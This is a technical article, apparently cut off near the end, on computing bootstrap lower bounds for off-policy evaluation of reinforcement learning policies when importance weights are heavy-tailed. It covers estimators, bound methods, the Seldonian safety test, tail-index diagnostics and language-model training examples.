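# Bootstrap lower bounds on policy performance when importance weights are heavy-tailed

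## What is a bootstrap lower bound on a policy's performance?

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. For example, a policy might choose which advertisements visitors to a website see, or set the dose of a drug. Trying out a new policy can be expensive or dangerous, but records from an older policy are often available. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate how well another, the target policy, would perform.

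An estimate of a policy's performance can be too high by chance, so a cautious user also wants a lower bound. This is a number, computed from the same data, that should be at or below the target policy's true performance with a stated probability, such as 95%. The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing data, is a popular way to compute one.

### Reweighting what another policy did

Each record is a trajectory, one complete run of the decision process: a state, an action, the reward that followed, the next state, and so on for T steps. Its return, R, is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. A policy's performance, V, is its expected return.

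Simply averaging the recorded returns would measure the behaviour policy. To learn about the target policy, one has to give more weight to the trajectories that the target policy would produce often, and less to the others. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the target policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) for the same probability under the behaviour policy. The importance weight of a trajectory is the product of the per-step ratios:

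w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ), for t = 1, …, T

The product involves only the two policies. The environment's own randomness (which state follows which) is the same under both, so it cancels, and w equals the probability of the whole trajectory under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Call these two probabilities p(τ) and m(τ) for a trajectory τ. The importance-weighted return, wR, then has the right expected value when the behaviour policy collects the data:

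E[wR] = Σ m(τ) · (p(τ)/m(τ)) · R(τ) = Σ p(τ) · R(τ) = V

That line proves that the importance-weighted return is unbiased, provided m(τ) is above zero wherever p(τ) is. The analyst also has to know the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, compared several estimators that build on this identity. In one of their experiments the behaviour policy picked between two actions with equal probability, while the target policy took the first action 80% of the time. The per-step ratio is then 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the first action and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the second. Suppose that trajectories have two steps, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that five trajectories came out like this:

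| Trajectory | Per-step ratios | Weight | Return | Importance-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 × 1.6 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.4 × 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The ordinary importance sampling estimator is the plain average of the last column, (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ, which here is 3.60/5 = 0.72. It is unbiased and also consistent, meaning that it converges to V as the number of trajectories grows. In small samples, however, it can give estimates higher than any possible return. For example, five copies of trajectory 1 would give an estimate of 2.56, although no return can exceed 1.

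The per-decision estimator splits each return into its rewards and multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that moment, since later actions can't have affected it. In trajectory 2, the first reward has weight 1.6 and the second has weight 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. Precup and colleagues proved that this estimator is also unbiased and consistent, and it usually varies less.

Self-normalized importance sampling (many papers say "weighted") divides by the sum of the weights instead of the sample size, giving Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ, or 3.60/4.64 ≈ 0.78 in the example. A huge weight now appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns. However, the estimate is biased, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) describes. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, leaving an unbiased estimate of the *behaviour*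 policy's performance. As trajectories accumulate, the estimate shifts towards the target policy's performance, so the estimator is still consistent.

### Resampling five numbers

To judge how far 0.72 might be from the truth, we would ideally have the behaviour policy collect five new trajectories repeatedly and see how much the estimate varies. We don't have those extra samples. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that the bootstrap instead replaces the population with an estimate of it and samples from that. The estimated population is normally just the data, with equal probability on each observation. For the five importance-weighted returns, the procedure runs as follows.

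1. Draw five numbers from the five, with replacement, so that some may appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the mean of this resample.
3. Repeat many times and keep all the means.

One resample might be 0.16, 0.48, 0.16, 0.08, 0.32, with a mean of 0.24. Another might be 2.56, 0.08, 2.56, 0.32, 0.48, with a mean of 1.20. In practice a computer draws a few thousand resamples at random; Hesterberg recommends 10,000 where accuracy matters. With five numbers there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely ordered resamples, so one can list them all. In 1,024 of them, about a third, 2.56 never occurs, so the mean cannot exceed 0.48.

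The resampled means are supposed to show the spread and shape of the estimation error. They add no information about V, because they centre on 0.72 whatever the value of V, and drawing more resamples will not change that.

In off-policy evaluation, the analyst should resample whole trajectories, because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which resampling single transitions lost this dependence and gave inaccurate estimates of the error. With the self-normalized estimator, the analyst keeps each resampled trajectory's weight and return together and recomputes the ratio of sums for each bootstrap sample.

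### From resampled estimates to a lower bound

Several methods can turn the resampled estimates into a bound, and they can give very different bounds. We write V̂ for the original estimate, δ for the allowed error rate (5% here), and q(p) for the p-quantile of the resampled estimates, which is the value that a share p of them do not exceed.

The percentile bound is the raw quantile q(δ). Hanna and colleagues compute it by sorting the B resampled estimates from low to high and taking the one at position δB, rounded down. In the example, q(0.05) = 0.19, a value that comes entirely from resamples without the largest observation, 2.56. If that observation were 256 instead, the estimate would rise to about 51, but the percentile bound would stay at 0.19.

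The basic bound, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile, assumes that resampled estimates scatter around V̂ the way V̂ scatters around V. With δ = 0.05, a resampled estimate exceeds V̂ by more than q(1−δ) − V̂ only 5% of the time, so V̂ should exceed V by more than that amount only 5% of the time. Subtracting the amount from V̂ gives the bound 2V̂ − q(1−δ). Here q(0.95) = 1.58, so the bound is 1.44 − 1.58 = −0.14, which is useless because the return cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues use the two-sided version of this rule.

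BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". It goes back to the quantiles of the percentile method but changes which quantile to read. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z the δ-quantile of that distribution, −1.645 for δ = 5%. In the formula that DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, give, the bound is q(p) with

p = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

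The bias term z₀ is Φ⁻¹ of the share of resampled estimates that fall below V̂. If exactly half do, z₀ is zero. The acceleration a describes how fast the standard error changes as the quantity of interest changes, and for a mean one can compute it from the data's skewness:

a = Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)³ / ( 6 [Σ(Xᵢ − X̄)²]^(3/2) )

where the Xᵢ are the observations and X̄ is their mean. (For other estimators, one leaves out each observation in turn, recomputes the estimate, and puts the average of these estimates minus each one in the place of Xᵢ − X̄.) With z₀ = a = 0 the formula returns the percentile bound. The justification is that BCa limits are exactly right if some increasing transformation of the estimate has a normal distribution, with a constant bias in standard-error units and a standard error that changes linearly. The user never has to find that transformation.

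In the example, 1,604 of the 3,125 resampled means lie below 0.72, so z₀ = 0.03, and the long right tail gives a = 0.11. The formula then selects the 9% quantile instead of the 5% quantile, which raises the bound to 0.22. The shift was larger in one of DiCiccio and Efron's examples, where the lower limit moved from the 5% to the 15.7% quantile.

The studentized bound, or bootstrap-t, is based on the estimate's error measured in standard errors. Each resample j has its own estimate Vⱼ and standard error sⱼ, which give tⱼ = (Vⱼ − V̂)/sⱼ. If s is the standard error in the original sample, the bound is V̂ minus s times the (1−δ)-quantile of the tⱼ. In the example, s = 0.47 and the quantile is 1.45, so the bound is 0.05. Estimators without a formula for the standard error require a second bootstrap inside every resample. DiCiccio and Efron warn that the method can be numerically unstable, and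 even the toy example has a resample, five copies of 2.56, whose standard error is zero.

Student's t-test needs no resampling. It uses the same standard error but takes its multiplier from a table that is correct when the mean is normally distributed. For five observations, the multiplier is 2.13.

| Method | 5% lower bound in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 5% quantile of the resampled means | 0.19 |
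| Basic | twice the estimate minus the 95% quantile | −0.14 |
| BCa | 9% quantile of the resampled means | 0.22 |
| Studentized | estimate minus 1.45 standard errors | 0.05 |
| Student's t | estimate minus 2.13 standard errors | −0.27 |

Five observations are far too few for serious use, but the same data and the same 5% gave bounds from −0.27 to 0.22. The user cannot tell from the arithmetic which of them is a 95% bound.

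### Coverage, error rate and overlap

The test of a lower-bound method is its coverage. Suppose the behaviour policy collects a thousand separate data sets of the same size, and an analyst computes a lower bound from each. Coverage is the share of these bounds that are correct, meaning at or below V, and the error rate is the share that exceed V. The nominal level, 1 − δ, is the coverage the method is designed to achieve. These terms describe the procedure over repeated samples. A single bound is either right or wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing V.

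A lower bound fails only when it is above the true value. Coverage figures for two-sided intervals can hide how often this happens because they combine the errors at both ends. DiCiccio and Efron give an example with blood counts from 20 HIV-positive patients, where the target was a 5% chance of error at each end. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, had about a 12% chance of error at the lower end and 1% at the upper end. A lower bound also needs to be informative as well as correct, since zero is always a correct lower bound on a return that cannot be negative but is of no use to the user.

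Coverage has a second meaning in reinforcement learning. When Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that coverage is the gatekeeper for learning from fixed data, the term refers to how well the data represent the states and actions that the target policy would visit. A less ambiguous name for the action side of this is overlap, the extent to which the behaviour policy takes the actions that the target policy would take. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) explains that reweighting can evaluate every conceivable target policy only if the behaviour policy takes every action with positive probability. If the behaviour policy never takes an action that the target policy would take, no weight can make up for the missing data, and when returns are never negative, the importance sampling estimate is too low on average. Poor overlap between the two policies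 produces the extreme weights that put a statistical procedure's coverage at risk, but coverage can be poor even when every weight is finite.

### The safety test of 2015

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses the lower bound to decide whether to deploy a new policy. The user picks a baseline, the lowest acceptable performance, and an allowed error rate δ. In the paper's experiments, the baseline was an estimate of the existing policy's performance and δ was 5%. The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a single promising policy, the candidate, and the rest to compute a lower bound on its performance. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the baseline, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

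If the test passes a candidate that is worse than the baseline, the bound is at or above the baseline while the true performance is below it, so the bound exceeds the true performance. The test can therefore pass a worse candidate only when the bound is wrong. If the bound is wrong in at most 5% of samples, the test passes a worse candidate at most 5% of the time. This guarantee depends on the bound's actual error rate. In the five-number example, with a baseline of 0.20, the policy would pass the test with the BCa bound and fail it with any of the other four bounds.

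Later work kept this design. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) generalized it to a framework for "Seldonian" algorithms, which let users set limits on undesirable behaviour and a tolerated probability of breaking them. If the algorithm finds no solution, the user can go back to the existing one. An algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" trivially satisfies the paper's definition, so the aim is to give that answer less often without breaking the limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains language models in the same two stages, choosing a candidate and then testing its safety, with a bound from Student's t-test.

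Thomas and colleagues tested three bounds: a concentration inequality, Student's t-test, and BCa with 2,000 resamples. The concentration inequality holds for any distribution of non-negative importance-weighted returns but tends to be very cautious. They call an algorithm "safe" if it proposes a policy below the baseline with probability at most δ, assuming only that the environment is a partially observable Markov decision process whose rules for generating states and rewards do not change over time. The version with the concentration inequality is safe. The other two are "semi-safe", meaning that their safety also depends on an assumption that is false but reasonable. The t-test assumes that the average of the importance-weighted returns is normally distributed, and BCa assumes that resampling reproduces the true distribution of that average well enough.

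They defend semi-safe methods partly by arguing that real environments change, so the assumption of a fixed decision process is also false, and with many trajectories it may be a more serious error than the false assumption behind the semi-safe methods. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa, and that error rates in their own experiments stayed well under 5%. The first argument is reasonable, but it depends on having many trajectories, and how many is enough depends on the weights. The medical precedent is weaker because the cited studies concern the prediction of coronary heart disease, and a good record there is little evidence about averages in which one trajectory can outweigh all the others. They also acknowledge that for some distributions both the t-test and BCa may have error rates above δ.

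Hanna and colleagues, who adopted the term "semi-safe" for their bootstrap bounds, distinguish them from bounds based on concentration inequalities. A concentration inequality sets an upper limit on the error rate, whereas a bootstrap bound only approximates the allowed error rate, so the actual rate in a finite sample can be higher or lower.

Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples even when the data are normal, because the bootstrap standard error is slightly too small and the method makes no allowance for uncertainty about it. Hesterberg calculates that with five normal observations, such an interval misses 7.7% of the time on each side instead of the nominal 2.5%. With skewed data, theory predicts that one-sided errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n for the percentile and basic methods and 1/n for BCa and the studentized bootstrap. These rates come from expansions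 in the mean, variance and skewness of the data, and they assume that those quantities are finite. Hesterberg also simulated samples from an exponential distribution, which is skewed but has a fairly light tail. To bring both one-sided error rates between 2.25% and 2.75%, the studentized bootstrap needed about 100 observations, the percentile method about 2,400, Student's t about 4,800, and the basic bootstrap more than 8,000. The comparison did not include BCa.

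## When are importance weights heavy-tailed, and can the data show it?

The bootstrap's theoretical error rates assume finite variance and skewness, and importance-weighted returns may have neither. Even when the variance is finite, it can be so large that no realistic sample reveals it. An analyst with a single data set often can't distinguish this case from infinite variance, although the two differ mathematically.

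### The tail index

A quantity W has tail index α if P(W > t), its chance of exceeding t, falls roughly as t^(−α), up to factors such as logarithms that change more slowly than any power of t. With α = 1.5, for example, values above 100t are 1,000 times rarer than values above t. The moment E[W^r] is finite when r is below α and infinite when r is above it, so the variance is infinite when α is below 2, and there is no finite skewness when α is below 3.

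Importance weights can't have a tail index below 1, because their expected value is always 1 (this is the identity E[wR] = V with R = 1). The bound depends on the tail of the importance-weighted return, wR. If returns are bounded, this tail can't be heavier than the tail of w, but it can be lighter if the return shrinks towards zero on the trajectories with the largest weights.

### One Gaussian action

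Suppose a policy makes one decision, such as a drug dose, by drawing from a normal distribution. The behaviour policy has variance σ_b², the target policy has variance σ_e², and both have mean m. The weight of action a is the ratio of the two densities:

w(a) = (σ_b/σ_e) · exp( ½(a − m)² · (1/σ_b² − 1/σ_e²) )

If the target policy varies less than the behaviour policy, the exponent is never positive and no weight exceeds σ_b/σ_e. If it varies more, the weight grows without limit as the action moves away from m, and w exceeds t when

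(a − m)² > 2 ln(tσ_e/σ_b) / (1/σ_b² − 1/σ_e²)

Under the behaviour policy, the chance that (a − m)² exceeds x is about exp(−x/2σ_b²), again ignoring slowly changing factors. Putting the right-hand side of the inequality in place of x gives

P(w > t) ≈ t^(−α), with α = σ_e² / (σ_e² − σ_b²)

The tail index depends only on the ratio of the target policy's variance to the behaviour policy's. The index is 3 at a ratio of 1.5, 2 at a ratio of 2, and 1.5 at a ratio of 3. So a target policy whose standard deviation is only about 1.7 times the behaviour policy's gives weights with infinite variance.

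Exponential distributions behave the same way. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, note that the weights have infinite variance when the target's mean is more than twice the mean of the distribution that supplied the data. In an earlier version of that paper, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) simulated a target mean three times as large, for which α is also 1.5. They chose this case because few people would consider such a pair of distributions pathological. The estimates still made big jumps after 100,000 draws.

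Adding more steps of the same kind does not change the tail index α. With T independent Gaussian actions, the squared deviations add up, which only multiplies the tail probability by a power of ln t. The tail index alone is therefore a poor measure of how much harder evaluation becomes as the horizon grows.

If both policies are Gaussian with variance σ² and their means are d apart, the weight is log-normal and all its moments are finite. Its second moment is exp(d²/σ²), which is about 8,100 when the means are three standard deviations apart.

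### Propensities near zero

Importance weights can also have infinite variance when actions are discrete, if the behaviour policy's probabilities come arbitrarily close to zero. In causal inference, the propensity score e(X) is the probability that a person with characteristics X receives a treatment. To estimate the average outcome if everyone were treated, one weights each treated person by 1/e(X) and everyone else by zero. This is off-policy evaluation with a single step and a target policy that always treats.

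Ma, Sasaki and Wang (2024) point out in *Testing Limited Overlap* that a normal limit for this estimator requires a finite second moment. For the weight alone, the second moment is E[1/e(X)], because a person with propensity e receives the weight 1/e with probability e, and e · (1/e)² = 1/e. They describe propensities near zero by P(e ≤ s) ≈ s^(1/ξ), where a larger ξ means more people with tiny propensities. The weights then have α = 1 + 1/ξ, and their variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1. This includes propensities distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, for which ξ = 1.

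If every propensity is above some fixed positive number, the weights are bounded, so their variance is finite. This also holds for any problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed horizon, provided that in each state the behaviour policy has a positive probability of taking every action the target policy might take.

### Fifty steps with two actions

However, a finite variance may not help much. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the target policy takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The second moment of this factor is ½(1.8² + 0.2²) = 1.64, so the second moment of the weight over T independent steps is 1.64^T. The median trajectory contains each action equally often, so its weight is (1.8 × 0.2)^(T/2) = 0.6^T.

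| Steps | Median weight | Largest possible weight | Second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 357 | 141 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 127,000 | 20,000 |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10¹² | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ |

At 50 steps the average weight is still 1, but it depends on trajectories that almost never occur under the behaviour policy. The first action appears at least 45 times in 62% of the target policy's trajectories, but in only about two in a billion of the behaviour policy's.

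The true average weight is 1, and the average over a sample of 10,000 trajectories has a standard deviation of about 2,350. In a typical sample of this size, the best-matched trajectory has 38 first actions and a weight of 20.5, three more have 37 first actions, and eight have 36. The average weight in that sample is 0.003, with an estimated standard error of 0.002, so an analyst who didn't know the true average might conclude that it is certainly below 0.01. Only about 3% of samples of this size have an average weight above one half.

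These weights are bounded, so all their moments are finite and the central limit theorem applies. Theorems about infinite variance do not strictly apply and are useful here only as a guide to finite samples. In a sample of 10,000, the largest weights are so far below the bound that they look like draws from an unbounded distribution. Vehtari and colleagues make this point generally and illustrate it with a D-dimensional normal target and 10,000 draws from a Student-t distribution, which keeps the weights bounded for every D. By 128 dimensions only a few weights were practically different from zero, and at 1,024 dimensions the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any weight in the sample.

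Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, relate the number of trajectories needed to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, L, which is the average logarithm of the weight under the target policy. They prove that if the log-weight usually stays within about s of L, exp(L + O(s)) trajectories are enough for an accurate estimate. With only exp(L − O(s)), the estimate is likely to be wrong for at least some returns, including a return that always equals 1. In the two-action example, each step adds 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 to L. Fifty steps give L = 18.4, and exp(18.4) is about 100 million trajectories. The standard deviation of the log-weight is 4.7, so the threshold could be roughly 100 times higher or lower, but 10,000 trajectories would still be too few.

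A sample size based on the second moment would be even larger, in the tens of billions. Chatterjee and Diaconis use two-action examples like this one to show that a sample size based on variance can be far larger than accuracy requires.

By the same measure, the Gaussian action with α = 1.5 is an easy problem, with a divergence of only ½(3 − 1 − ln 3) = 0.45, although its variance is infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate. So infinite variance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a bad estimate. A confidence bound is more demanding than an estimate because it also requires the distribution of the error.

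The calculation changes when rewards are sparse. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and success is rare, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the target distribution with the target's distribution among successful trajectories. The calculation then depends on how often the behaviour policy produces successful trajectories. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) closes the gap between the two halves of this version of the result with a single necessary and sufficient condition for consistency.

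### Language models

A language model is a policy that chooses one token at a time, so a response of a thousand tokens has a horizon of a thousand. If each token is 1% more likely under the target policy, the response's weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with data from an older policy, states that the variance of such response-level weights grows exponentially with length. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) calls them "extremely heavy-tailed".

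For a given prompt, a language model's importance weights are bounded as long as the older policy can produce every response, because the vocabulary and the response length are finite. Their variance is finite but huge, as in the 50-step example. If the older policy never samples its least likely tokens, overlap fails.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, on competition mathematics, using responses from a policy ten updates behind the current one. At each step they computed the effective sample size of the response-level weights, a measure of how many responses contribute to a weighted average, as a share of the batch. This share declined gradually and then collapsed, after which the two policies moved sharply apart and accuracy on held-out problems fell. This happened even though the training method capped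 large weights at 8. The collapse shows that a few responses dominated, but it does not identify a tail index, since a large finite variance would have the same effect as an infinite one.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied single-token ratios instead. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on arithmetic puzzles while keeping the policy that generated the responses fixed. The effective sample size fell below half after 11 steps, three steps earlier than a normal approximation predicted, and they attribute the early drop to the heavy tail. At the same step, importance-weighted training began to differ from ordinary training by more than two ordinary runs differ from each other. If the effective sample size for single-token ratios falls this far in 11 steps, it should fall this far much sooner for products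 of hundreds of them.

Training methods can avoid the problem by changing the weights. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) normalizes the product for length, because otherwise changes in a few tokens can make it fluctuate dramatically. In the example above, taking the geometric mean reduces the weight from 21,000 to 1.01. *VESPO* objects that responses of different lengths then receive the same weight even though their true weights differ. That may be tolerable in training, where the weights only have to point the update in a useful direction, but in evaluation, length normalization means the importance sampling estimate is no longer unbiased.

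### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the most common diagnostic. For n weights it is

ESS = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. It is 2.8 for the five trajectories in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues explain the name by noting that, if the weights are only weakly correlated with the quantity being averaged, a weighted average has about the same variance as an ordinary average of ESS observations.

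In large samples the formula estimates n/E[w²]. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates this quantity to the chi-square divergence between the two distributions, which is E[w²] − 1. When the weights have infinite variance, n/E[w²] is zero, but the formula never returns less than 1. Any finite sample also gives a finite estimate of E[w²], which tends to keep growing as more data arrive.

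In the typical sample of 10,000 trajectories from the 50-step example, the effective sample size is 2.1. An analyst who saw this would know that something was badly wrong, despite the reassuringly small standard error of 0.002.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the standard error can be misleading. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance of the average is very likely to fall below it, and this sample size is the same whatever the two distributions are. A rule that stops sampling once the estimated variance is small would therefore very likely stop by then, even on problems that need far more data. The sample size in their proof is impractically large (up to 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the result is mainly theoretical. They also simulated a case equivalent to 100 two-action steps, with a target policy that takes the first action 70% of the time. The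 estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million draws, which falsely suggested convergence. They have no proof that self-normalized diagnostics, such as the effective sample size, fail in the same way.

They propose their own diagnostic, the largest weight's share of the total, max wᵢ / Σwᵢ, averaged over repeated samples, and suggest a threshold such as 0.01. In the 50-step sample the share is 0.68. The averaging is a problem in off-policy evaluation, since an analyst usually has one data set and cannot collect hundreds more under the behaviour policy. Vehtari and colleagues add that this statistic varies a lot between samples, even large ones.

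### Estimating the tail

The Hill estimator uses only the largest weights. Sort the weights from high to low, w₍₁₎ ≥ w₍₂₎ ≥ …, and choose a number M of them to treat as the tail. The estimator is

Hill = (1/M) Σ [ ln w₍ᵢ₎ − ln w₍M+1₎ ], for i = 1, …, M

If the tail follows an exact power law above some threshold, then for weights above it, the logarithm of the ratio of a weight to that threshold has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator averages these logarithms to estimate 1/α. A value of 0.4 corresponds to α = 2.5, and a value of 0.67 to α = 1.5.

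M is difficult to choose because a small M gives a noisy estimate based on few observations, while a large M includes weights from the middle of the distribution, where the power law may not hold. In theory, M should grow with n while M/n shrinks to zero, but this condition does not determine which M to use with 500 trajectories.

Pareto k, the diagnostic that Vehtari and colleagues developed, estimates the same quantity, k = 1/α, by fitting a more flexible curve. They take the M largest weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution. For k ≠ 0 its density above the threshold u is

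p(y) = (1/σ) · (1 + k(y − u)/σ)^(−1/k − 1)

where σ sets the scale and k the shape. With 10,000 trajectories the fit uses the top 300 weights, and with 100 it uses the top 20. The earlier version of the method also pulled the estimate towards 0.5 with the force of ten extra observations. In a sample of 100, that would turn a raw value of 0.8 into 0.7.

| Estimated k | Corresponding α | Interpretation by Vehtari and colleagues |
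|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 2 | finite variance, so the central limit theorem holds |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 2 | infinite variance, but their smoothed estimates remain reliable with about 2,000 draws or more |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 | the sample needed for an accurate estimate soon becomes impractical |
| above 1 | below 1 | the sample behaves as if the mean did not exist |

For smaller samples they lower the limit of 0.7 to 1 − 1/log₁₀(n), which is 0.67 for 1,000 draws and 0.5 for 100. The rule comes from an approximate minimum sample size of 10^(1/(1−k)), which is 100 draws at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at k = 0.7, and ten billion at k = 0.9.

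The thresholds need care in a safety test. They concern the typical error and standard error of an estimator that replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, whereas a lower bound needs the right error rate in one tail. The Gaussian example has k = 0.67, so with enough data it would pass the 0.7 threshold despite its infinite variance. Passing does not show that an ordinary bootstrap bound computed from the raw weights is reliable. For such a bound, the relevant threshold is 0.5, or about 0.33 if the skewness must be finite as well as the variance.

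The analyst should apply the diagnostic to the importance-weighted returns as well as to the weights. Vehtari and colleagues recommend this when the quantity being averaged is unbounded or can approach zero. When that quantity can be negative, they fit both tails and use the larger k.

Both tail estimators can exceed 1, although the true k of importance weights never does. In the 50-step sample, the Hill estimate from the 300 largest weights is 2.1. This is wrong as an estimate of the true tail, because the weights are bounded, but it describes how the average behaves at this sample size much better than the true tail index would. Vehtari and colleagues defend Pareto k for this reason, and in their high-dimensional example it rose above 0.7 as the effective sample size collapsed.

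### A test that starts from infinite variance

An estimate of 0.45 for k is consistent with finite variance, but 20 observations are too few to prove it. Ma and colleagues instead make infinite variance the null hypothesis, E[1/e(X)] = ∞ or ξ ≥ 1, so the analyst has to find evidence against it. Rejecting this null indicates that any lack of overlap is mild.

The test inverts the M smallest propensities, subtracts the smallest inverse from each, and divides by the range, so that the values run from 1 down to 0. This removes the unknown location and scale, so the large-sample distribution of the rescaled values depends only on ξ. When the tail is heavy, the largest value is usually far from the rest. A likelihood ratio then compares how well values of ξ below 1 and values of 1 or more fit the rescaled data. Unlike the theory of the Hill estimator, the theory behind this test holds for a fixed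 M, so the analyst can restrict the test to a few extreme observations.

In simulations with 2,000 observations at the boundary, ξ = 1, the test wrongly rejected infinite variance in 4% of samples when M was 5 and in 9% when M was 100, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Its power was modest. When ξ was 0.67, which corresponds to α ≈ 2.5 and so to finite variance, it correctly rejected in 16% of samples when M was 25 and in 50% when M was 100. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the variance is infinite.

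Ma and colleagues tried the test on two well-known data sets. One combines 185 participants in a US work-experience programme with 2,490 people from a general survey. For propensities near zero, the p-values were between 0.52 and 1, so infinite variance remained possible. The other covers 5,735 hospital patients, some of whom received a heart catheter. Its p-values were around 0.3 when the test used the 25 smallest propensities (M = 25), but 0.00 when M was 75 or more. Because the result can change with M in this way, Ma and colleagues recommend reporting it for a range of values.

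This test treats the weights as too heavy-tailed unless the data show otherwise, which suits a safety decision better than accepting them until they look bad. The test was designed for a single treatment decision, but Ma and colleagues also describe a version that uses only treated people, whose inverse propensities are the non-zero importance weights. The null hypothesis of that version is equivalent to α ≤ 2. In principle, one could apply the same calculation to the weights of whole trajectories if their tail follows a power law.

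### Tails that the sample has missed

All these diagnostics are computed from the recorded weights, so the trajectories that cause the trouble cannot affect the result if they are absent from the data. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example in which their own diagnostic fails. In policy terms, the behaviour policy chooses uniformly among N actions, while the target policy puts slightly more than half its probability on one action and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That one action has a weight of (N + 1)/2, and every other action has a weight of ½.

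With a million actions, 99% of samples of 10,000 records do not contain the important action. The weights in those samples are all equal, so the effective sample size is the full 10,000, the largest weight has a share of 0.0001, and the Hill estimate is zero, even though the true second moment of the weights is about 250,000.

Comparing the average weight with its known mean of 1 would catch this case. Here the weights average ½, so half of the target policy's probability is missing from the sample. The check also catches the 50-step sample, where the average is 0.003, but it works only when a lot of probability is missing. Suppose the behaviour policy takes some action once in a million decisions and the target policy takes it 1% of the time. That action has a weight of 10,000 and adds 100 to the second moment. In a sample without it, the weights average about 0.99, and ordinary variation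 among the other weights can easily hide the shortfall.

Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a thick tail can look thin in a constructed example, but report that in their simulations and applications they have seen this only in very small samples. Those simulations and applications mostly involve smooth distributions, in which moderately large values carry information about the extreme ones. This may not be true of the weights when a behaviour policy has a rare exploratory action or a safety rule almost always blocks one choice.

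Chatterjee and Diaconis observe that computing the required sample size usually takes knowledge of the target distribution that nobody has. In off-policy evaluation, an analyst who knows both policies has part of that knowledge, because the weights depend only on action probabilities. For each state s, the analyst can compute Σ π(a|s)²/μ(a|s), the second moment of the one-step ratio. Its maximum over states, raised to the power T, is an upper bound on the second moment of the trajectory weight. Likewise, T times the largest one-step Kullback–Leibler divergence is an upper bound on L. In the 50-step example both bounds are exact, and an analyst could have used them to find the problem before collecting any trajectories. The bounds can be far too high if the worst state is rare, and they are only as accurate as the recorded probabilities of the behaviour policy.

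## Why does the ordinary bootstrap fail when the variance is infinite?

A bootstrap bound has roughly its nominal error rate if resampled estimates scatter around the original estimate as estimates from new samples would scatter around the true value. For an average with finite variance, this becomes true as the sample grows. If the tail index α is below 2, it doesn't, because a few of the largest observations determine the bootstrap distribution however many trajectories there are.

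### Consistency

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the importance-weighted returns, X̄ their average and X̄* the average of a resample of size n. The bootstrap uses the distribution of X̄* − X̄ over repeated resamples of one data set to approximate the distribution of the estimation error, X̄ − V, over repeated data sets. It is consistent if, with both differences on a common scale (for example, multiplied by √n), the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions tends to zero as n grows.

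If the bootstrap is consistent and the limit distribution is continuous, the error rate of the basic bound converges to δ. The percentile bound also needs the limit to be symmetric around zero, because it uses the lower quantile of the resampled errors, while the basic bound uses the upper quantile. A normal limit meets both conditions.

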